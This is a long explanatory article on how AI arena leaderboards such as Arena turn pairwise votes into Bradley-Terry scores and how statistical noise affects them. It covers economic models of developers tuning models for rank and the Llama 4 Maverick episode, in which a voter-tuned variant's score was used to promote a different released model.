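# Tuning AI models for arena leaderboards, and whether the tests that catch manipulated earnings and exam scores can detect it

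## How an arena turns votes into a score

An AI arena is a public website where people put the same question to two AI models, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses the votes to rank the models. The largest such site, Arena, ranked 427 language models in November 2026. Developers have good reason to want a high rank, and some ways of getting one raise a model's score more than they improve the model.

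Accounting researchers and economists have built statistical tests to detect the same behaviour in company earnings and school exams. Whether such a test could work on an arena depends on how the arena calculates its score, how much of the score is luck, and which votes an outsider can obtain.

### The platform

Arena started as a doctoral research project at UC Berkeley. It launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group behind it. The project later became LMArena. According to Arena, its founders formed a company in 2025. In January 2026 they dropped the "LM" (for "language model"), which Arena said it had outgrown. The site now also ranks models that make images, videos and web pages.

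In December 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported 130,000 votes on some 40 models. In June 2026 *$100M in eight months*, by the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The text ranking, which people usually mean by "the leaderboard", uses a fraction of those votes. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 on 22 November, about 50,000 more than four days earlier (Arena, 2026).

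### One vote

A user types a prompt, the site shows answers from two models side by side, and the user picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Users can also choose two models to compare by name, but only votes cast without knowing the names count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. After each vote, the site draws a new pair. Some models appear under codenames because developers test unreleased versions on the site.

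Ties are common. The top model in one of Arena's live tables had 4,273 votes, while the top model in the version of the ranking that excludes ties had 3,309. These are probably the same model, in which case nearly a quarter of its votes were ties.

Arena excludes some anonymous votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists filters that remove votes where an answer gave away the model's identity, votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and text prompts that mistakenly ask for a picture. Since May 2026, according to the changelog, Arena has also converted a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models and counted the resulting votes. Prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from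 the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the chat. Arena estimates the size of both biases and corrects for them.

After all this, each vote is one row in a long table: first model, second model, winner.

### From votes to strengths

Ranking models simply by the share of battles each one wins would ignore the strength of their opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out. A model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is.

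Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The odds that A beats B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins. Here the odds equal e to the power *a* − *b*, so the gap between two strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so only the gaps are meaningful, and the overall level of the scale is set by convention.

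The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the set of strengths that would make the recorded votes most probable. This is called maximum likelihood. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the quantity being maximised. For every pair of models, it multiplies the number of times the first beat the second by the logarithm of the predicted probability of that result, then adds up these products. In the plain version of the fit, the strengths chosen make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

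The fit can compare models that never met. Suppose A won 60 of 100 battles against B, and B won 60 of 100 against C. Each result gives the winner odds of 1.5 to 1. Gaps in strength add, so odds multiply, and the fit predicts that A would beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, a win rate of 69%. A vote between B and C can therefore change A's score, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) confirmed on Arena's public data in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

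Until December 2023, Chatbot Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS then switched to the Bradley-Terry fit, which takes all votes together and gives old and new votes equal weight, because it produced much more stable ratings and more precise estimates of their uncertainty. Arena has since added refinements, including an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers (LMSYS, 2024).

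### From strengths to points

A strength of 0.115 means little to most readers, so the platform rescales. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives the recipe, which is to multiply by 400 and add 1,000, and describes the change as purely cosmetic. The aim is to land in the familiar range of chess ratings. On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of *d* points translates into a win rate like this:

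P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 20-point lead has a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)), or 0.529, so it should win about 53 battles in 100. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points.

| Lead in arena points | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 56 | 58.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, and the second-placed model scored 1,520. This is a narrow lead, which implies that voters would prefer Carbon's answer to the other model's 51 times in 100.

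### How much of a score is luck

A score comes from a finite number of votes, so different voters would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

If a new model has 3,000 votes and wins about half of them, the standard error of its win share is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near an even split, a small change in win share changes the log-odds by four times as much, so the standard error in log-odds is also four times as large. For a model with n votes, that is 2/√n. With 3,000 votes it is 0.037, which is about 6 points on a scale with 174 points per unit of log-odds.

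Such noise is usually reported as a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the voting were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true strength. For the model with 3,000 votes, the interval extends 12 points to either side.

This calculation treats the opponents' strengths as known exactly, so it is worth checking against the intervals that Arena publishes. They agree well:

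| Votes for the model | Interval from the formula | Interval Arena published |
|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

At high vote counts, the published intervals are slightly wider than the formula's, probably because the opponents' scores are also estimates. Both sets of intervals may still be too narrow, because the formula treats every vote as independent. Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, and one person's votes on similar prompts are unlikely to be fully independent.

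Halving the standard error of a score takes four times as many votes. A comparison of two models also includes the error in both scores. With 3,000 votes for each model, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points, so a 20-point lead is probably real, but a 7-point lead could easily be due to chance. Each model would need about 19,000 votes before the confidence interval around a 7-point lead excluded zero.

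### Why ranks are fragile

Small changes in score can move a strong model a few places, because the top scores are very close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in 58% of comparisons, a gap of 56 points over 19 places, or about 3 points a place. In November 2026 the top 15 models were even closer, with 34 points between first and fifteenth. A newcomer with 3,000 votes has about one chance in six of scoring too high by at least one standard error, which is 6 points, or two or three places at the top of the table.

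The battles between two particular models don't settle their order alone. Hays and colleagues report tens to hundreds of votes per pair. With 100 votes, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point edge over 50% that a 20-point lead in score implies. The ranking works because the fit pools each model's thousands of votes against all its opponents.

Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank without ties for each model, along with a "rank spread" that shows this uncertainty. Arena defines the best rank a model could hold as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In the live table with the 4,273-vote leader, the leader's spread ran from first to third, and the fourth-place model's ran from third to tenth.

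However, the 95% confidence level of these intervals applies to each model separately. With 427 models on the board, about 21 should have a true strength outside their interval by chance alone, and those whose scores are too high will tend to rank above where their true strength would place them.

### What has to be true for the score to mean something

Singh and colleagues set out the conditions under which a Bradley-Terry score is a fair estimate of strength. One is unbiased sampling, which means the votes used in the fit must be representative of what voters would say about the model. A developer who collects votes on several versions and publishes only the luckiest result breaks this condition, even if every vote is sincere.

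Unequal numbers of votes are a lesser problem. Singh and colleagues found that in early 2025 some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from Reka, a smaller company, peaked at 3.3%. Having fewer votes makes a model's score noisier but does not in itself raise or lower it. A model with a tenth of the votes has about three times the standard error.

A chain of battles must also link every model to every other, because two groups of models with no battles between them can't be placed on one scale. Retiring models weakens these links. Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues examined, Arena had cut 205 to almost no new battles without announcing it, so comparing them with newer models depends on battles involving other models. This matters much less for comparing the leaders, which are all in rotation at the same time, than for comparing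 a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

Conditions also have to be stable. The fit treats a model as the same competitor throughout, as Fleisig and colleagues note, and gives last year's votes the same weight as yesterday's. The voters and their prompts should not change much either, but the May 2026 rule change altered the mix of prompts, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

The mix of prompts matters because a model can be better at some kinds of prompt than others. Arena (2026) also publishes a ranking based only on software prompts, and its order differs from the overall ranking. On 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at its high setting, was tenth overall and fifth on software, while Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth overall and ninth on software. The overall score is an average over whatever people happened to ask, so it can move when the questions change, even if no model has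 changed and nobody has manipulated anything. A test for manipulation has to distinguish these shifts from those caused by manipulation.

### Which votes the public can see

Anyone with the votes can redo the calculation, because LMArena has released *Arena-Rank*, the program behind the leaderboards, under an open-source licence. Its only inputs are the two models in each battle and the winner. The votes are harder to get. Arena shares a portion of them with researchers, and according to its FAQ, this data consists of prompt text, outcomes and pairings.

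| Public data | What it contains | Size and period |
|---|---|---|
| Current leaderboard | Score, interval, vote count and rank spread of each model | 427 text models, November 2026 |
| Past leaderboards, which Singh and colleagues assembled | Ratings, dates, vote counts, developers | 14,300 records, January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Vote log | Outcomes with dates, no prompts | 1.9 million votes, April 2023 to January 2025 |
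| First preference set | Outcomes with prompts and answers | 100,000 votes, same period |
| Second preference set | Outcomes with prompts | 140,000 votes, released July 2025 |

Current scores are public for every ranked model, so a test that needs only a list of scores can run on the present leaderboard, but a test that needs individual votes can run only on older models. The two sets of votes that include prompts contain about 240,000 votes in total, compared with the 9.2 million used for the November 2026 ranking.

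The leaderboard includes a codenamed model's score only if the developer releases that model and it meets Arena's rules, so versions that a developer tried and dropped do not appear there. To count them, Singh and colleagues had to collect 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025.

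## Why a developer gains by tuning for rank, and what counts as manipulation

Developers test unreleased versions on an arena because a high rank helps sell a model. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. Part of that correlation must arise because good models both rank high and sell well. But a developer who believes that rank itself attracts customers will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be improving the model.

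### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, describes its origin in *Whither Now?* (1997). In 1970 the Bank published estimates of how much money people and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue against direct limits on bank lending, in place almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could manage without them.

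The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought much of the growth came from how banks responded to the new rules. Banks competed for large deposits by offering much better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

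A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, stayed predictable. Other countries had similar trouble, and the relationship that failed worst almost always involved the central bank's preferred measure. In a joking footnote in 1975, Goodhart wrote that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators such as test scores. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart did.

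If Goodhart's law holds, an arena's scores stop tracking how useful models are. Campbell's law implies that the models themselves may also end up worse, because developers spend their time on winning votes.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail, and all four can occur on an arena leaderboard.

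The regressional mechanism can operate without bad intent. If a score equals true quality plus random noise, anyone who picks the highest score is selecting partly for luck. A model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If the true strengths of a developer's variants also have a standard deviation of 6 points, then on average half of a variant's lead over the others is luck, and one that scores 12 points above the average is probably only about 6 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest mechanism to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly.

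How much harm the noise does depends on its distribution. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), it does little harm if the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, a higher score can go with lower quality among the highest scores. Luck in arena votes does little harm because an average over thousands of votes is close to normally distributed, but the gap between what voters like and what is useful might not be normally distributed.

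In the extremal mechanism, a relationship holds over the usual range but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its limit. On an arena, friendlier answers might also be more helpful when all the models are moderately friendly. A developer who pushes friendliness much further may get flattery, and past votes contain little evidence about how useful such answers are.

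Answer length illustrates the causal mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against an imperfect automatic judge, supposes that informative answers tend to be longer and better. Length would then correlate with quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. If voters take length as a sign of quality, a developer can raise a model's score by padding its answers. This is one reason for Arena to adjust for length and formatting.

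Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less than before. Similarly, a developer who learns what voters in general like could raise its model's scores on two arenas at once, which would make each arena a poor check on the other.

The adversarial mechanism involves someone who knows how others will use a measure and has different goals from theirs. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. On an arena, a developer could exploit the way the fit pools all votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested how a model's rank changes when someone adds ten copies of whichever other model helps it most. Models typically gained one to seven places, and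 one rose from 19th to 4th.

The mechanisms often occur together, and an adversarial developer can use any of the others. But they leave different evidence. A lucky score tends to fall as new votes come in, while a gain from flattery or padding lasts as long as it sways voters.

### Where the effort goes

Economists have a standard model of what happens when a reward depends on only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

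George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) concerns a related problem that remains even if the measure contains no noise. A measure works well as a basis for pay if the actions that raise it most also create the most value.

On an arena, the developer is in the worker's position, and customers and investors are in the employer's. An example with invented numbers shows how the reward shifts effort. Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of engineering time to divide between correctness (*c* weeks) and presentation (*p* weeks), with diminishing returns to both. The model's usefulness is the arena score it would get if voters could check every answer.

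Gain in usefulness = 4√c + 2√p

Gain in arena score = 2√c + 4√p

For the same amount of time, presentation adds half as much usefulness as correctness does but twice as many points to the score. The best way to divide the time depends on what the developer's income depends on:

| What customers reward | Weeks on correctness | Weeks on presentation | Gain in usefulness | Gain in arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
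| Usefulness only | 80 | 20 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Both equally | 50 | 50 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Arena score only | 20 | 80 | 35.8 | 44.7 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row raises the score by 9 points and lowers usefulness by the same amount. The developer has broken no rule, and the model is still far better than it was before the 100 weeks of work. But a developer rewarded for the score produces only 80% of the usefulness the same effort could have produced.

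That 80% measures Baker's match between score and value. If the two pairs of coefficients, (4, 2) and (2, 4), are drawn as arrows on a graph, the cosine of the angle between them is (4 × 2 + 2 × 4)/20, or 0.8. If the arrows pointed the same way, rewarding the score would be as good as rewarding usefulness.

Arena can't use Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, which is to weaken the reward. As Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives*, the designer of a leaderboard controls how the evaluation works but not what a high rank is worth to developers. Changing the evaluation can still help. If Arena's adjustment for formatting halved the effect of presentation on the score, from 4√p to 2√p, a developer who cared only about the score would split the time evenly, and usefulness would be 42.4, or 95% of the maximum.

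Developers may also try to change the evaluation itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) includes this in a model where firms also divide their investment between real quality and optimising for the test. A firm benefits if the test gives more weight to its strengths, so it has more reason to lobby when the stakes are higher or the test's designers are easier to influence.

### What counts as manipulation

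A useful definition of manipulation is any action that raises a measure more than it raises what the measure stands for. It covers much more than cheating and applies regardless of intent.

By this definition, a higher arena score is innocent when the model has improved and gives more correct answers or writes better code. The score can also come from tuning for voters, where a developer changes the model so that arena users prefer its answers, whether or not they are better for other purposes. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. A third possible cause is selected luck, where a developer tests many variants and publishes the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues found that one developer privately tested 27 variants before a release.

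Researchers in other fields draw similar lines. In accounting, the usual distinction is between operating decisions, accounting choices and fraud. For school tests, the education researcher Daniel Koretz distinguishes teaching from coaching and cheating. The categories line up roughly like this:

| What people do | On an arena | In company earnings | In school tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve performance | Make answers more accurate | Sell more or cut waste | Teach the subject better |
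| Change their work to suit the measure | Tune for voters | Make operating decisions to hit a target, such as postponing research | Coach students on quirks of the test |
| Choose what to report | Publish the luckiest variant | Make favourable accounting choices, such as a low estimate of unpaid bills | Report the best of several attempts |
| Falsify the record | Rig votes | Commit fraud, such as booking sales that never happened | Cheat, such as by correcting students' answers |

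A manager can make operating decisions to run a company better or merely to make this year's figures look good. Tuning for voters resembles the second kind of decision. It changes the model itself, so an investigator who checked only whether the votes were genuine would find nothing wrong. Selected luck is closer to an accounting choice, because it inflates the reported score without changing the published model.

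Chen and colleagues make a distinction similar to Koretz's between training on the test data, where a model learns from the actual questions, and training on the test task, where a developer prepares the model for the kind of question and the style of marking. Training on the task is harder to detect, and the rules of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) often don't forbid it. Arena users keep writing new prompts, so memorising old ones has limited use, and tuning for voters is mostly training on the task.

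Gordienko and colleagues study the more blatant kind. They compare a benchmark made up of many datasets to an election in which each dataset is a voter. Training on a dataset is like bribing that voter, and they assume it moves the model to first place on that dataset without changing its results elsewhere. They calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to rank first overall. On a suite of 24 difficult tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores and 22 if it used average win rates against the other models. Win rates limit what a developer can gain from one dataset, because the most a model can do there is beat every other model.

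An arena also ranks models by wins, but this result offers it little protection because tuning for voters can improve a model's chances on nearly every prompt at once. A developer doesn't have to win over the "voters" one at a time.

### The case for pleasing voters

A serious objection to calling any of this tuning manipulation is that people use AI models to get answers they can read and act on, so clear layout and a pleasant tone are part of the product. An arena is meant to measure what people prefer, and on this view a developer who gives them more of what they prefer has made a better model.

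The numerical example supports part of this argument. Even the developer who cared only about usefulness spent 20 weeks on presentation. That work raised the score more than it raised usefulness, so it fits the definition of manipulation, but it also helped users. The definition covers actions that make a score less accurate, whether or not they harm users. Presentation work starts to harm users after 20 weeks, because any further time would help them more if spent on correctness.

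There is also some evidence that arena scores reflect what people want outside the arena. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared Arena's rankings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text. But a model 150 points behind the leader would win only about 30% of its battles against it. The comparison therefore suggests that people mostly avoid weak models, but it can't show whether a model that gains 10 points by tuning becomes more useful.

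Whether tuning for voters is manipulation therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure only which answer an arena user will pick, tuning is an improvement by definition. But voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and companies and programmers also use the ranking to choose models for work that arena users never see. A gain that exists only in arena votes misleads them.

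### When developers compete

A developer's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. Chen and colleagues treat this as a game in which each developer has a model with fixed underlying ability and can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark. More ability and more training both raise the score, but training has diminishing returns. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the training.

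They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. They prove that if one exists, the ranking matches underlying ability and no developer pays for special training. The lowest-ranked developer gains nothing from training that doesn't lift it past a rival, so it does none. The developer above it can then keep its rank without training, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the table.

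But this equilibrium disappears if any developer can overtake the next model for less than the gain in rank is worth. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the second-placed developer can take the lead for 2. It will do so, for a net gain of 4. The former leader then has reason to respond, and the two keep outspending each other until one finds the race too expensive and stops. The other can then cut back too, but that makes overtaking cheap again, so no set of fixed choices is stable.

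Developers seem likely to tune for rank at the top of Arena's table, where scores are so close that a small gain can move a model up one or more places.

Chen and colleagues propose that a benchmark's organisers give every model the same training on the task before testing it. They tried this on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using a test of common-sense reasoning. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the order would have taken at least 384,668 more. They extrapolated that figure from far less training, but it is plausible that shared training makes the order harder to change, since models that have had plenty of practice gain little from more. This would be hard to do on an arena, because many of the models are proprietary and the organisers would have to train each one to please voters.

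Raman and colleagues assume that developers want a high win rate, whatever their rank, and that they divide investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics. This makes competition less intense. A 1-point lead over a rival can move a model up a place, but it raises the model's expected win rate against that rival only from 50% to 50.1%. If returns to investment diminish fast enough, the game has a stable outcome. If small differences in quality have a very large effect on who wins, there may be no stable outcome, and developers then leapfrog each other as in Chen and colleagues' game. So how intensely developers compete depends partly on whether customers look at scores or only at ranks.

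The same study examined Arena's published scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most where they were behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in a category, its next leading model typically gained 4.8 points more there. Some of this could be luck, because a model with an unluckily low score looks both further behind and easier to improve on. To estimate this effect, the researchers randomly split 116,257 battles into halves and compared the scores from each half. Luck alone produced a gain of about 1 point for every 10 points of gap, much less than the 4.8 in the real data.

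The top of the leaderboard also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Developers still had different strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either stronger in every quarter than its overall level would predict, or weaker in every quarter. Cohere, for example, did persistently well in creative writing. If the quarters were independent, chance alone would produce almost no such streaks. They are not fully independent, because the same model can remain a developer's best for several quarters.

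None of this shows that developers were manipulating their scores. A model would also improve most where it lagged if its developer were fixing weaknesses for customers, and Raman and colleagues say they can't establish whether the rankings caused the convergence. An unusually large gain in a weak category is therefore not suspicious by itself.

### How a detection penalty changes the best strategy

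The games so far leave out the possibility that a developer gets caught. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, add it to a game-theoretic model of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data. While building a family of French-English models, they decided not to remove benchmark questions from their own training data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly. They also deliberately trained a version on the test questions, which reached competitive benchmark scores but wrote moderately worse.

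In their game each developer chooses a contamination level *c* between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here *c̄* is the average level among the other developers, and *m* is the value of outscoring them. The loss of general quality is *αc*. The probability of detection, *p(c)*, rises with *c*, and *β* is the penalty. The fixed cost *γ* applies only if *c* is above zero.

If *m* is no larger than α, a developer never gains by contaminating. If *m* is larger, a developer that contaminates does best at the level where a little more would add as much expected penalty as net benefit. It then compares that outcome with not contaminating. Because c̄ affects both options equally, it drops out of the comparison, and every developer makes the same choice.

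To illustrate the penalty's effect with invented numbers, let m = 3, α = 1 and γ = 0.2, and let the probability of detection be c², so that light contamination is hard to spot.

| Penalty β | Best level of contamination | Gain compared with staying clean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Contaminate |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Contaminate |
| 6 | 0.17 | −0.03 | Stay clean |

Developers contaminate less as the penalty rises, and they stop once it passes 5. Below that point, they are all worse off than if they had all stayed clean. With a penalty of 4, everyone contaminates equally, so nobody gains an advantage, and each gets a payoff of −0.70 instead of 0. But a developer that stayed clean alone would get even less, −0.75.

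The same game can describe tuning for voters, with *c* as the amount of tuning. The penalty would then be mostly damage to a developer's reputation, since tuning often breaks no rule. The function p(c) is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects manipulation of a given size. Power against small amounts of tuning matters most. Without the fixed cost in the example, the best level of tuning would be 1/β for any penalty of 1 or more. This level shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero, because a small amount of tuning would be almost impossible to detect.

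## Llama 4 Maverick: a version tuned for voters

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two AI models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Both were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick, the larger of the two, as excellent value for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (The platform had stopped using Elo ratings in 2023, but people still used the name.) That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

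Meta did not release the version that earned that score. Besides calling the arena model an "experimental chat version", Meta also labelled it "optimized for conversationality", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Both hints were easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison first reported the second place as if the released model had earned it, then added a correction.

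By 7 April, soon after Maverick's release, several testers had found that it performed very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the standing instructions Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes.

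LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the tuned version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its rules and test the released version. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard.

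### How large the gap was

Meta published the score of 1417 without a confidence interval, and news coverage focused on the released version's rank. In March 2026, neighboring top models were about 3 points apart. At that spacing, a fall of 30 places gives a rough estimate of 90 points for the gap between the two versions' scores. The leaderboard has become more crowded over time, so the gap in April 2025 was probably larger.

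| Gap in arena points | Expected win rate of the tuned version against the released one |
|---|---|
| 90 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 66.6% |
| 150 | 70.3% |

The exact figure should be in the full leaderboard history that Arena has since released.

Chance in the voting can't explain a gap of this size. The tuned version had at least 2,000 votes, so its interval was at most about 15 points either side. If the released version had only 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, its interval was about 22 points either side. The interval around the gap would then be about 26 points either side, much less than the 90-point gap itself. Some of the gap could still come from picking a variant that scored well by luck, because Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta.

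The rank is weaker evidence of how good the released model was. The Decoder pointed out that older models such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that score differences were often small. A model in 32nd place could still be a sensible choice for many purposes.

### How the tuned answers differed

Researchers could still compare the two versions after the tuned one was no longer available, because the published battles included its answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the same prompts to the released version and paired each new answer with the tuned version's recorded one. Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits, such as enthusiasm or formality.

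Their measure, called strength, combines how often a trait distinguishes the two answers with how consistently it points to the same version. Suppose a trait distinguishes the answers on a share *r* of the prompts, and the tuned answer shows more of it on a share *p* of those. Then

strength = r(2p − 1) = rp − r(1 − p)

A trait's strength is the share of prompts where the tuned version showed more of it, minus the share where the released version did. A strength of 0.97 therefore means the tuned version showed more of the trait on at least 97% of prompts.

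| Trait | Strength | Prompts where the tuned version showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.97 | At least 97% |
| Bold and italic text | 0.96 | At least 96% |
| Enthusiasm | 0.95 | At least 95% |
| Compliments on the user's question | 0.92 | At least 92% |
| Friendliness | 0.92 | At least 92% |
| Casual language | 0.83 | At least 83% |

Differences this consistent are unlikely to come from a few unusual prompts, and they match what readers saw in the battles. A commenter on the blog thezvi complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open with praise for the question, and that replies to simple questions often exceeded 1,000 words. The commenter and The Decoder also mentioned emoji, but emoji use was not among the ten traits that most distinguished the versions.

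It is harder to establish whether the tuned answers were less useful. The released version followed the requested output format more strictly on at least 14% of prompts, which matters to a programmer whose software has to read the answer. But the comparison can't show which version was more accurate. When Findeis and colleagues compared the AI judge's choices with their own on 101 pairs of answers from other models, the choices matched 95% of the time for length but only 64% of the time for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. They did not check its judgements of enthusiasm or compliments this way.

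The same researchers also examined what voters reward, using 10,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024. Formatting and length had the strongest links with winning, at 0.17 and 0.16. A link of 0.16 means the longer answer won about 58% of the time, counting undecided pairs as half a win. If length itself caused those wins, a model that always wrote more than its opponents would gain about 56 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because longer answers often contain more information.

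Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole gap between the two Mavericks. When LMArena adjusted its scores for those two features, the tuned version fell only from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder. Its tone may have won votes too, and some of its answers may have been better.

### What people at Meta said

Meta did not directly explain the gap at first. When The Verge asked about the arena version, the company replied that it experiments with many custom variants, heise online reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the uneven quality people were seeing came from services that were still setting up the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test sets.

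Al-Dahle's denial could be true without explaining the tuning, because a developer can tune a model for voters without training it on test questions. Setup problems might have hurt the released version's early results, but its results did not recover after services had time to fix them. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Maverick at 35th when he interviewed Meta's chief executive in *Mark Zuckerberg*.

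Zuckerberg was more direct, telling Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version was not tuned this way. He also said that optimising too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray" and had not produced the product people used most. Zuckerberg was explaining a poor result, so he had a reason to make the ranking sound easy to game. But if tuning is as easy as he said, developers are strongly tempted to do it.

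In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he was referring to the team using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. This suggests that the practice went beyond the arena, although the article doesn't identify the other benchmarks. His remark doesn't mean that Meta invented scores or trained on test answers.

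LeCun's evidence has limits. By his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving the company amid disagreements over its direction. He also told the newspaper that Zuckerberg had been "really upset", had lost confidence in everyone involved and had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, the people responsible faced serious consequences once the tuning became public.

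Using different versions for different benchmarks is misleading even if every score is accurate, because customers can't get all the results from one model. Meta's claim about value for money, for example, combined the price of the released Maverick with the arena score of a version that wrote longer answers. Companies that host AI models usually charge by the amount of text, and an answer twice as long costs about twice as much to produce. Meta didn't offer the version that voters had liked, but if it had, customers would have had to pay more for each answer.

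### How the rules changed

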